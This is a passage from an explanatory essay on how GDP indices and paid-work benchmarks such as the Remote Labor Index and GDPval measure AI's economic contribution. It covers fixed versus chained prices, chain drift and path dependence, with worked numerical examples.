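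Forecasters had the more practical complaint that, after the switch, nobody could state manufacturing's exact share of real GDP. The bureau could still calculate how much manufacturing contributed to growth. It gave up this kind of share, which would be 91 percent for desk work, because the growth rates that came with it had become too unreliable.

### Wentworth's defence of old prices

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2021 essay that old prices are the right ones for judging how much technology changes the world. American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Yet a laptop, an internet connection and a phone with maps of the whole country would each have cost the average person in 1960 at least a hundred years' income, if anyone could have supplied them.

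Wentworth explained the puzzle with an economy that produces only apples and brass. It starts with three units of each, priced at $1 per unit. The price of brass then falls to $0.10 and production rises to 15 units, while apples stay the same. Output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36 percent at the new ones. Statisticians tend to use recent prices, so Wentworth concluded that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. If so, the smooth growth of GDP is not evidence that AI will advance smoothly. Even after a sudden jump in AI, statisticians would calculate growth at the prices that followed the jump, which would give almost no weight to whatever AI had transformed.

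Wentworth acknowledged in a disclaimer that the essay's account of the statistics no longer fits the main American series. A chained index gives brass its full weight when the price of brass starts to fall, and a small weight only near the end of the fall. Wentworth still expected the conclusion to hold over long periods, but whether it does depends on demand. If σ is above one, buyers spend more on brass as it gets cheaper, and brass comes to dominate measured growth.

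Critics also pointed out that a collapse in price can be unimportant. Nobody can buy a 2058 wine today at any price, and in 2058 it will probably cost a few dollars. Its price will have fallen from infinity, but people in 2058 will be no better off. Another critic imagined a cheap way to make caviar and a car that runs on it. Valued at today's caviar prices, the fuel would add enormously to GDP, although the streets would look much as they do now.

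Fixed-year prices also run into a budget problem. A rich buyer in 1960 might have traded a hundred houses for one smartphone, but the country did not have enough houses to buy phones for everyone at that rate. Wentworth accepted that hundredfold growth is an overestimate on any reasonable view, but argued that using current prices leads to an underestimate, because it values the first phone, which might run a bank, at the price of the billionth.

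These objections seem to rule out using 1960 prices to measure how strange the present would look to people from 1960. An ordinary GDP curve is still compatible with a revolution in a small part of the economy, but this is much less reassuring about AI. Electronics took up little of anyone's budget when their prices began to fall, whereas desk work starts at half of all spending in the two-work economy. If spread over two years, a gain of 82 percent means growth of about 35 percent a year, which would not look normal in any chained index. Only an index at post-AI prices, which shows growth of 9 percent, would come close to hiding it.

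### A fixed basket of freelance projects

Researchers who test AI on paid work often use fixed prices, usually without calling them that. They list tasks, record what people charged for each one, and test every new model on the same list.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The team recruited 358 freelancers, gathered 550 samples of their work and rejected more than half. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work, along with the time and cost the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few cost more than $10,000, and the total cost was $143,991.

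Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Dollars earned is the sum of what the professionals charged for those projects. Dividing it by what they charged for all the projects gives base-year coverage of a very small economy, with every project weighted by its human price.

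| AI agent (2025) | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |

The dollar shares are about half the automation rates or less, because the agents succeeded mainly at cheap projects. Weighting projects by dollar value also changes the ranking, since GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more.

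Automation rates have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first on its current leaderboard at 21.25 percent (51 of the 240 projects) and GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83 percent.

Part of the increase comes from more generous test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a budget of $30 per project for the original tests. By July, the Center allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, gave each project up to 24 hours, and had added a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work until the first improved it. The Center also found that success rates did not fall on projects that take a person longer. If newer models no longer succeed more often on small jobs, their dollar shares may be close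 to their automation rates, but the July update did not include dollars earned.

Mazeika and colleagues also introduced "autoflation", the percentage by which AI cuts the cost of the whole basket. For each project, it takes the cheapest method that produces acceptable work:

1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the professionals' costs).

If no AI agent completes a project at lower cost, the professional's cost stays in the sum. In the two-work economy, the old basket of 50 units of each kind of work cost 100. With AI it costs 50.5, so autoflation is 49.5 percent. This is half a point below the base-year coverage of 50 percent because buyers still pay for the AI. As AI gets cheaper, autoflation approaches coverage.

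This measure avoids the inflated value of the 450 extra units because it counts only savings on a basket that people bought at the old prices. But the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if clients knew in advance which projects AI could do. If a client tried AI on all 240 projects and each attempt used the full $50, the attempts would cost $12,000, or 8 percent of the basket's value. At $150 each, they would cost a quarter of the basket's value. Having someone check the results would add to the cost.

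Scale Labs' page on the index lists a slightly different measure from autoflation: the percentage saved on each project, averaged over all projects. Suppose AI does a $100 project for free and fails at a $900 one. The average saving is 50 percent, while autoflation, the saving on the total cost, is 10 percent. The average gives cheap projects the same weight as expensive ones, so autoflation is the better guide to what the whole basket costs.

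### Tasks from high-earning occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. An occupation qualifies as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60 percent of its tasks as digital, using the task lists in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

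Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file, and the average task takes an expert seven hours. A task's dollar value is the estimated time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compare unlabeled work by the AI and a professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, and human graders agree 71 percent of the time.

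At the launch in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. More recent results mostly use a different scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports Elo ratings, which rank models by how often one's work beats another's. The testing firm Artificial Analysis produces these ratings from an adapted version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 tops its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866 points. The scale sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Because the reference point is a model and not a professional, a rating of 1,866 can't be converted into a share of human work.

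The 84.9 percent isn't a share of economic value either, because the headline score counts wins and ties without weighting them by value. Wages determine which occupations enter GDPval, but the graded set has five tasks from each occupation, regardless of its wages. The occupations' combined pay equals roughly a tenth of American GDP, and even a perfect score would cover only the parts of those jobs that fit the test.

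The list of tasks matters at least as much as the weights. GPT-5.5 matched professionals in 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons and on 6.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. People could quote either figure as the share of valuable digital work that the model can do. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer, averaging 29 hours, and often call for 3D models or video. GDPval's instructions also spell out the full context of each task, which removes the work of finding out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance declined when they supplied less context.

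Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful. But they think the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions.

### From task lists to the whole workforce

Exposure estimates use the same idea to measure base-year coverage for the whole workforce. An analyst takes a list of the tasks in every occupation, judges which ones AI could do, and weights each task by the hours or wages that go into it.

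Jones and Tonetti assumed, as a rough 2026 figure for a growth model, that cognitive work earns half of all labour income. If AI could do all cognitive work and no physical work, it would cover 50 percent of American wages and probably a somewhat smaller share of labour time, because cognitive work tends to pay more per hour. The figure includes all the work AI could reach without robots, which is more than AI can do well today.

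Measuring how much of that work AI does well takes many tests. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. They asked whether AI's abilities jump suddenly on narrow groups of tasks or improve gradually across many, and found mostly gradual, broad improvement. This is a problem for coverage, which classifies every task as one AI can or cannot do. If AI is getting slightly better at thousands of tasks at once, a small change in the required quality could reclassify tasks that account for a large share of wages.

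AI's success rate on such a list also has to be multiplied by the share of working hours that the listed tasks fill. If text-based tasks filled 40 percent of working hours and AI did 60 percent of them well enough, weighted by time, it would cover 24 percent of working hours.

### What the lists leave out

The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, projects that require client contact (such as tutoring), and work in teams (such as project management). It also excludes jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. GDPval omits manual work, tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, and tasks that require confidential personal data, proprietary software, or communication with other people.

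Most of these exclusions make the tests easier to run and grade, but they also remove much of what makes a job difficult to hand over. Coverage of the list therefore probably overstates coverage of remote work. However, the Remote Labor Index also leaves out back-end programming, which AI is good at, and that exclusion creates a bias in the other direction.

The lists also go out of date. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. A basket of projects from before 2025 will look less and less like what clients buy.

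Mazeika and colleagues argue that this matters less for AI than for earlier machines. When electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could learn work that calculators could not do. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn tomorrow's jobs too. That is plausible for a system that scores close to 100 percent. If it scores 21 percent, people can still move to the other four-fifths of the projects, and clients can spend their savings from the automated work there.

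## Chained indices, which update the prices every year

Fixed prices and fixed task lists both go out of date. A chained index avoids this by measuring growth between neighbouring years, at those years' own prices, and multiplying the growth factors together. If output grows by 4 percent in one year and 5 percent in the next, the index rises by 9.2 percent over the two years (1.04 × 1.05 = 1.092). The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has calculated American real GDP this way since 1996.

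Even neighbouring years have different prices, so each link in the chain needs a formula for combining them.

### Formulas for a single link

The Laspeyres index values both years' quantities at the earlier prices. The Paasche index, named after the German economist Hermann Paasche, uses the later prices:

Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀.

In the two-work economy, output grows 1.09-fold by the Paasche index and 5.5-fold by the Laspeyres index. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the international guidelines for national accounts, treats the two formulas as equally justifiable because there is no reason to prefer one year's prices to the other's.

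The American economist Irving Fisher popularised a compromise, the geometric mean of the two:

√(Laspeyres × Paasche).

In the example, the Fisher quantity index is the square root of 5.5 × 1.09, so output grows 2.45-fold. The index treats both years alike, so comparing them in reverse order gives exactly the reciprocal. Multiplying it by the matching Fisher price index also gives the change in total spending. Here the price index is 0.225, and 0.225 × 2.45 gives 0.55, which matches the fall in spending from 100 to 55.

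The Törnqvist index, named after the Finnish statistician Leo Törnqvist, works with spending shares instead of prices. It raises the growth factor of each kind of work to the power of its average spending share in the two years, then multiplies the results:

Π (q₁/q₀)^((s₀+s₁)/2),

where s₀ and s₁ are the shares and Π means multiplying over all kinds of work. Desk work's share falls from 50 to 9.1 percent, an average of 29.5 percent. Its quantity grows tenfold and hands-on work doesn't change, so output grows by a factor of 10^0.295, or 1.97.

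### From one jump to many small steps

These results all compare the economy before AI with the economy after it in one step. Chaining divides the change into smaller steps. Suppose the price of desk work falls from 1 to 0.01, dropping by the same percentage at each step, and buyers adjust their purchases each time with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. The table gives the total growth factor from each formula after chaining.

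| Number of steps | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 1.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 1.28 | 2.01 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 2.36 | 1.48 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |

With a hundred steps, the price falls by about 4.5 percent at each step, and the choice of formula hardly matters. As the number of steps increases, the values in all four columns converge to 1.82.

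In the limit of infinitely small steps, the formulas become the Divisia index, which the French economist François Divisia devised in the 1920s. As the IMF's manual on producer prices explains, Divisia assumed continuous data on prices and quantities and used calculus to split the growth of spending into a price part and a quantity part. The quantity part at any moment is

growth rate of output = Σ s × (growth rate of q),

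where s is the current spending share of each kind of work. Growth over a longer period is exp(∫ Σ s d ln q), which means adding up these moments and converting the sum back into a growth factor.

The example is simple enough to work out by hand. Let D be the quantity of desk work as a multiple of its starting level. With σ at 0.5 and hands-on work constant, desk work's spending share is 1/(1+D), which is one-half at the start and one-eleventh when D reaches 10. A 1 percent increase in desk work therefore adds 0.5 percent to output at the start but only 0.09 percent at the end. Adding up all the increases gives output of

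2D/(1+D)

times its starting level. When D is 10, that is 20/11, or 1.82.

The CES formula for total output gave the same 82 percent gain as the Divisia index. The two match because prices correctly measure the value of small increases, as in Hulten's theorem, and the Divisia index updates prices after every small increase, so errors never build up. Buyers are as well off as if they had received 82 percent more of both kinds of work, or about 91 units of each, provided that tastes stay the same and budget shares don't depend on how rich buyers are. If tastes change, the result can depend on the path that prices take.

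Comparing only the first and last years gives an inaccurate result because those years contain little information about what happened in between. The Törnqvist index uses the average of desk work's initial and final shares, 29.5 percent. But the share drops quickly at first and then levels off, so its average over the whole path is 26 percent. With a tenfold increase in quantity, that difference raises the result from 1.82 to 1.97. The Fisher index is further off because it gives half its weight to the Laspeyres index, which values all 500 units at the price buyers paid when they bought only 50.

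### How short the links need to be for AI

For most products, a year is a short enough step. According to BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), the bureau calculates annual growth with a Fisher index of two adjacent years and adjusts its quarterly figures to match. But if the price of all desk work fell as fast as Korinek and McKelvey estimate for AI output, the hundredfold drop in the example would take less than two years, and the chained Fisher index would show output roughly doubling. That overstates the true gain of 82 percent, though by much less than covering the whole drop in one step does.

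Shorter links help only if the price falls gradually, and when AI takes over a task, the price may collapse all at once. Suppose desk work consists of two equally large tasks, legal drafting and bookkeeping, and AI cuts the price of drafting to a hundredth in one year and that of bookkeeping in the next. Buyers end up with the same quantities as in the single-jump example, so the true gain is still 82 percent. But two chained Fisher links give 3.69-fold growth, a larger error than in that example.

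Each link values a tenfold increase in one task partly at the old human price. By the second year, drafting has become so cheap that bookkeeping's share of spending has risen from 25 to 32 percent, which gives the inflated figure even more weight. If desk work consisted of very many small tasks and AI took over one each year, the chained Fisher index would approach 20-fold growth. The Törnqvist index is much less inflated, with 2.11-fold growth for two tasks and about 2.3-fold for very many.

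This risk mainly affects researchers who build their own index from human and AI prices. Official statisticians may never record such a collapse, because they can treat AI drafting as a new product instead of a cheaper version of human drafting.

### Chained amounts do not add up

An index number such as 1.82 is awkward for anyone working with sums of money, so the bureau also publishes its series in chained dollars. It takes spending in a reference year, currently 2017, and scales it by the growth in the chained index since then. If buyers spent $200 on a component in 2017 and its quantity has since grown by 15 percent, the component comes to 230 chained dollars.

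The same calculation for the two-work economy, with the year before AI as the reference year, gives the following amounts.

| | Spending before AI | Growth factor | Chained amount after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Hands-on work | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total output | 100 | 1.82 | 182 |

The two components add up to 550, three times the total of 182. Dividing 500 by 182 gives desk work a "share" of 275 percent. Subtracting 500 from 182 leaves −318 for hands-on work, which actually stayed at 50 throughout.

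Each row is calculated correctly, but the rows use different prices. Desk work is a single product in this example, so its chained amount is its quantity at the pre-AI price. The chained total gives desk work less weight as its price falls. The total measures how much output has grown since the reference year, so it differs from what today's output would cost at that year's prices, which is 550.

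The "share" also depends on the reference year. With the year after AI as the reference, desk work's share of chained output is 1.7 percent before AI and 9 percent after it, although buyers spent half their money on desk work before AI. With either reference year, the ratio rises 5.5-fold because desk work's growth factor was 5.5 times that of total output, and this relative growth is all the ratio can measure.

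BEA's glossary entry *Chained-dollar estimates* warns against using chained dollars to calculate shares or contributions to growth. The bureau's tables include a "residual" line for the difference between the total and the sum of its parts, which here would be −368. Real economies show the same problem on a smaller scale. In a 2002 letter for the San Francisco Fed, Charles Jones calculated the ratio of American investment in equipment and software to GDP in two ways. Measured by spending, it rose from about 6 percent in 1950 to 10 percent in 2000. In chained dollars, it rose from about 3 to nearly 12 percent, and Jones noted that this version could one day exceed 100 percent. The ratio of a deflated "AI GDP" to real GDP may pass 100 percent sooner.

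### Whelan's corrections

Economists often made such mistakes after 1996, and the mistakes were worst for computers, whose prices were falling fastest. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) works through three examples with figures from the American national accounts.

Subtracting computer output in chained 1992 dollars from GDP in chained 1992 dollars does not show how fast the rest of the economy grew from 1996 to 1998. Computers had become much cheaper since 1992, so the subtraction removes far more than they had added to chained GDP. Real GDP grew by 3.8 percent a year over the period, while the remainder grew by only 2.1 percent. The difference wrongly implies that computers added 1.7 percentage points a year, nearly half of all growth.

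The correct method is to build a separate chained index for everything except computers. Whelan also gives a good approximation based on the Törnqvist formula, which needs only the totals and the figures for computers:

growth of GDP = θ × growth of computers + (1 − θ) × growth of the rest,

where θ is the average share of computers in spending over the two years. Solving for the last term shows the rest of the economy growing by 3.2 percent a year. Computers therefore contributed 0.6 points, even though computer output grew by 60 percent a year. These figures imply that computers made up only about 1 percent of spending.

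Another mistake is to treat a ratio of chained quantities as a share. The ratio of real investment in information-processing equipment, which includes computers, to all real equipment investment rose from 0.07 in 1970 to 0.50 in 1998, while the category's share of actual spending rose only from 22 to 34 percent. The ratios are not shares because real investment in the 24 categories of equipment adds up to more than the official real total, by 15 percent in 1998 and by 46 percent in 1960. Fixed prices would have produced proper shares, but the category's 1998 share would have been 48 percent at 1992 prices and 85 percent at 1960 prices.

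The third case shows that the problem goes beyond shares. Economists often estimate how fast the capital stock wears out by comparing investment with the change in the stock. With chained data, this method gives an average depreciation rate of 4.0 percent in 1960 and 8.3 percent in 1997, which overstates the shift towards short-lived computers. Computers made up a larger part of investment than of the capital stock, so chained investment grew faster than chained capital and the calculated rate drifted upwards. When Whelan instead averaged the depreciation rates of the individual types of capital, weighted by their current value, the rate rose only from 5.8 to 7.0 percent.

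### What the spending share still measures

The spending share is one of two statistics that remain valid under chaining. Whelan recommends it for questions about where resources go. Spending shares always add up to 100 percent and need no reference year.

Chained indices use these shares as weights, so the spending share also indicates how much a little more AI work would add to output now. It is a much poorer measure of how far AI's work has already grown. Whelan (2000), in *Balanced Growth Revisited*, found that durable goods, such as cars and machinery, showed no trend in their share of American business output at current prices over fifty years, even though their real output consistently grew faster than total business output for the last forty of those years. Falling relative prices offset the growth in quantity, much as they would for desk work if σ were 1.

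### Growth contributions

The other valid statistic is the growth contribution, the part of real output growth that comes from growth in one kind of work. For a Fisher index, the contribution of one component is

(p₀ + p₁/P)(q₁ − q₀) / Σ (p₀ + p₁/P)q₀,

where P is the Fisher price index for total output. The formula values each change in quantity at a mixture of the old price and the new price, after removing general inflation from the new one. Unlike chained amounts, the contributions add up exactly to total growth.

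BEA illustrates its indices with an economy of apples and oranges, which also serves as an example of how contributions work. In the first year, people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10. In the second, they buy 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20. Output grows 12.7 percent and prices rise 59.7 percent, as measured by the Fisher index. Entering these figures in the formula gives a contribution of 34.5 percentage points from apples and −21.8 points from oranges, which add up to 12.7. Apples therefore account for 272 percent of growth. Their share exceeds 100 percent because their growth has to make up for the decline in oranges, whereas desk work's 275 percent share was an error.

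In the two-work economy, desk work accounts for 100 percent of growth under any formula and any number of steps, because hands-on output doesn't change. If desk work had increased by only 1 percent, it would still have accounted for all of the growth, but total growth would have been much smaller. A growth contribution is therefore most informative when reported with total growth. The first doubling of desk work raises output by 33 percent, while the doubling from 250 to 500 units raises it by only 9 percent.

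Desk work's share of growth would also be lower if people had become more productive at other work. If hands-on output had risen steadily by a fifth while desk work grew tenfold, desk work would have contributed a little over four-fifths of growth.

A category with a small share of spending can contribute a large share of growth. Information-processing equipment made up about a third of equipment spending in 1998, but Whelan calculated that it accounted for 63 percent of the growth in real equipment investment between 1980 and 1998, up from 51 percent between 1960 and 1980. AI could likewise make up a few percent of the economy while producing most of its growth.

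Over periods of several years, analysts can add up the annual contributions, each multiplied by the previous year's level of real output. In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker describe a shortcut, calculating chained dollars with a reference year in the middle of the period. By this method, business equipment accounted for 10.1 percent of growth in the 1954 to 1957 expansion, compared with 6.2 percent in chained 1992 dollars. They warn that the shortcut can mislead when prices change rapidly. In the two-work economy, chained amounts based on pre-AI prices would attribute 550 percent of growth to desk work. A reference point halfway through, when the price is 0.1, reduces this to 127 percent, still well above the correct 100 percent.

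### Chain drift

Chaining has another weakness when prices go up and down. If all prices and quantities return to their starting levels, an index of output should too, but a chained index doesn't always do so. Statisticians call this error chain drift.

Suppose the price of desk work drops from 1 to 0.25 for a year and then recovers. With σ at 0.5, buyers increase their purchases from 50 to 100 units and then go back to 50. A chained Laspeyres index rises by 50 percent in the first year but falls by only 17 percent in the second. It ends 25 percent above where it started, although prices and quantities have returned to their original levels. Four such episodes would raise the index by 144 percent.

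The Fisher index avoids this error because its downward step exactly reverses its upward one. It can still drift when purchases respond to prices with a delay. Suppose desk work sells at half price for a year. Companies might bring orders forward and buy 150 units that year, 25 the next year at the normal price, and 50 again the year after. Three chained Fisher links then show output 5 percent above its starting level. After five such cycles, the error would be 30 percent.

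In its draft guidelines, the United Nations recommends chaining annual data anyway. Chaining brings the Laspeyres and Paasche results closer together when prices and quantities move steadily in one direction, as in the table of steps. If prices and quantities fluctuate and later reverse, chaining can give worse results than directly comparing the first and last years. The United Nations favours annual chaining because technological progress and rising incomes, which drive most long-term changes in relative prices, seldom reverse.

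The price of AI work of a given quality has so far fallen steeply, so drift is less of a danger than it is for products that often go on sale. Discounts or chip shortages could still make the price fluctuate from month to month. An analyst who switches from annual to monthly links to keep up with falling prices would need to smooth out these fluctuations first. Otherwise, the monthly links could add more drift than the jump error they remove.

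## When new goods make real output depend on the path taken

The chained index and the CES formula gave the same gain, 82 percent, in the two-work economy because all its buyers share the same unchanging tastes and divide their budgets in the same way however rich they are. Without these conditions, a chained index can give different results for two economies that start and end identical, even if statisticians record every price and quantity perfectly.

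### Why order does not matter when tastes are simple

Economists call preferences homothetic when budget shares depend on prices but not on how rich the buyer is. Someone with twice the income then buys twice as much of everything. A utility function U assigns higher numbers to bundles of goods that people prefer, and for homothetic preferences it can be chosen so that doubling every quantity doubles U.

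Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, sets out why chained growth then equals growth in U. Buyers adjust their purchases until relative prices match relative marginal utilities (the extra utility from one more unit of each good). Spending on a good is therefore proportional to its marginal utility, MU, times its quantity, q. With this form of U, the products MU × q add up to U itself, so each good's spending share s is MU × q / U. Weighting growth rates by these shares gives

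Σ s × (growth rate of q) = Σ MU × (change in q) / U = growth rate of U.

U depends only on the quantities people have now, not on the order in which they got them. Suppose hands-on output in the two-work economy doubles and desk output grows tenfold. If desk output grows first, real output goes from 100 to 182 and then to 333. If hands-on output grows first, real output goes from 100 to 133 and then to 333.

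The total is fixed at 233 points, but desk work adds 82 of them in one order and 200 in the other, because it is worth more when there is more hands-on work to go with it. So even in this well-behaved economy, AI's contribution to growth over a long period depends on when the rest of the economy grew.

### A welcome new good that slows growth

Actual preferences are not homothetic, since a starving person spends a larger share of their budget on food than a billionaire does. To show what can follow, Trammell describes an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. People then invent string quartets, and once there are a fair number of performances, their number grows by 1 percent a year. Total utility is the sum of the utility from each good, and each good can provide only a limited amount of utility, because people tire of eating apples or hearing the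 same piece.

A simple function of this type is c/(1 + c), where c is the quantity consumed. The utility from each good stays below 1 however much is consumed. With this function, a poor person prefers one unit of food (utility 0.5) to a tenth of a unit of each good (0.18). If both bundles are 100 times larger, the preference reverses, because 100 units of food give 0.99 while ten units of each good give 1.82. With homothetic preferences, scaling both bundles by the same factor never changes which one is preferred.

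When people have ten units of food and one of quartets, food is 25 percent of spending, so real output grows by 2 percent a year. After another 47 years, they have 100 units of food and 1.6 of quartets, food is 4 percent of spending, and output grows by 1.2 percent a year. Growth continues to fall towards 1 percent.

Food output in this economy still grows by 5 percent a year, and people have music as well. Yet if nobody had invented quartets, measured growth would have stayed at 5 percent, and real output would eventually have been arbitrarily many times higher. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) get the same result when workers have to leave farming to play music.

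The slowdown is the Baumol effect, but in this example an invention people want causes it, so banning string quartets would raise measured growth.

### The same ending after a detour

Trammell also removes the quartets again. The table shows the result for the utility function c/(1 + c), calculated in infinitely small steps to avoid the error that long links would cause.

| Step | Food | Quartets | Real output is multiplied by |
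|---|---|---|---|
| Quartets appear | 10 | 0 to 1 | 9.9 |
| Food becomes plentiful | 10 to 100 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Quartets disappear | 100 | 1 to 0 | 0.011 |

Together, the three steps multiply real output by 0.14, so the economy appears to have lost 86 percent of its output. An economy that went straight from 10 to 100 units of food would show a tenfold increase, even though both end with the same amount of food and no music.

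The loss of the quartets outweighs their arrival because food became plentiful in between. When people first have a full unit of quartets, they spend 75 percent of their budget on them. By the time the quartets start to disappear, that share has risen to 96 percent, so their decline counts for much more in the index than their growth did.

This dependence on history is called path dependence. It affects real output and any growth contribution that analysts add up over decades. AI's share of spending, its share at base-year prices and its base-year coverage are unaffected, because each uses a single year's prices.

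### When every good eventually becomes free

In a second model of Trammell's, the problem persists even under full automation. The quartets example doesn't cover this case, because something in it always remains slow to produce.

The model has an endless sequence of goods, and good number n becomes free at time n. Until then, its price is i, the time left. A quantity x of any good gives utility of 1 − e^(−x), so again no good can supply more than 1. People spend a total of ¼ at every moment. They do best by buying −ln(i) units of each good that is less than one unit of time from becoming free. They buy none of the goods further off, which still cost more than the first unit is worth to them.

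| Time until free (and price) | Quantity bought | Spending, relative to the average good on sale | Growth rate of quantity, per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

Each good's growth rate increases without bound as its price approaches zero, while its share of spending shrinks. Relative spending is −4i ln(i) and the growth rate is −1/(i ln(i)), so their product is 4 in every row. Real output therefore grows at a constant 400 percent per unit of time.

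Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so its production has in effect already exploded. This doesn't show up in growth because readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

The 400 percent figure means little by itself, because its unit of time is however long a good takes to go from its first sale to being free. If that is a century, the economy grows by 4 percent a year. If AI halved that time for every good, measured growth would double to 8 percent. So in this model a chained index misses the explosion in each old good but still captures some acceleration, because new goods arrive and become cheap more quickly.

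### When people get richer or change their minds

Specialists in index numbers already know this. Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, proved that the Divisia index is independent of the path if preferences are homothetic. But they warned in their conclusion, which Hillinger (2002) quotes in *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement*, that homotheticity is a "Santa Claus hypothesis" that experience contradicts. According to Trammell, most economists who study long-run growth assume homothetic preferences anyway.

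Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, measure how much the assumption matters. They ask how much larger a country's original resources would have had to be to make people as well off as they are now, judged by their present tastes. Unlike a chained index, this measure depends only on the starting and ending points.

The calculation treats changes in spending differently depending on their cause. Suppose Americans spend more on health care than in the 1950s because they are older and richer. A chained index weights the price changes of the 1950s by what people bought then. To compare the two periods from the point of view of today's consumers, Baqaee and Burstein weight those price changes by what today's consumers would have bought at 1950s prices.

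In the two-work economy, the size of the gain depends on why spending shifted. Desk work's share of spending fell from 50 to 9 percent while its quantity grew tenfold. If buyers were only responding to the lower price, they gained 82 percent. But the start and end prices and quantities would be the same if σ were 1 and tastes had shifted towards hands-on work, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right. With a shift in tastes, the gain would be 23 percent judged by the new tastes (10 to the power of 1/11, minus one) and 216 percent judged by the old ones (the square root of ten, minus one). A chained index shows 82 percent in either case.

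The possible error is smaller for the United States but still considerable. Baqaee and Burstein calculate that total factor productivity rose by 60 percent between 1947 and 2014, or by 78 percent if industries had kept their 1947 weights. The right figure for welfare is 60 percent if industries' shares changed only because relative prices changed, but about 46 percent if they changed only because of rising incomes and new tastes. The same two explanations imply that consumption per person grew by a factor of 4.3 or 3.5, respectively, from 1947 to 2019.

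Path dependence can also appear within months. In 2020, the Covid-19 pandemic changed both what Americans wanted to buy and what industries could produce. Baqaee and Burstein simulate a recession and recovery in which demand changes before supply in both phases. Real consumption falls by roughly 10 percent and then rises by roughly 16 percent. It ends as much as 6 percent above its starting level, even though every price and quantity has returned to where it began.

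### Gaps that better data could fill

The more familiar complaint about GDP is that it leaves things out. A free service has a price of zero, so it has no weight in real consumption however much people use it. A new product has no earlier price to compare with, so GDP doesn't count what buyers gain when it becomes available.

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) estimate these missing values from how much money people would accept to give up a product. To value Facebook, they asked a representative sample of American internet users to choose between access to the site and sums of money. Some choices could have real consequences, which gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. Adding the estimated benefits to the usual GDP figures gives GDP-B, where B stands for benefits.

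Facebook added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth from its launch in 2004 to 2017. The researchers also ran a lottery at a Dutch university to value smartphone cameras, and estimate that smartphone improvements add about 0.63 points a year. That estimate is less certain than it looks because it relies on a laboratory sample.

One objection is that GDP already includes the advertising that pays for free services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that advertisers pay for views regardless of how much the viewer benefits, and that Wikipedia has no advertising. Another objection is that users give up data and attention in exchange for these services. The surveys allow for this, because people subtract those drawbacks when they decide how much money they would accept to give up a service. The surveys can also show a gain where GDP shows a loss. When WhatsApp replaced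 paid text messages, GDP reflected the lost sales but not the benefits of the free service. Free AI chatbots that replace paid advice would have the same effect, and researchers could survey their users in the same way.

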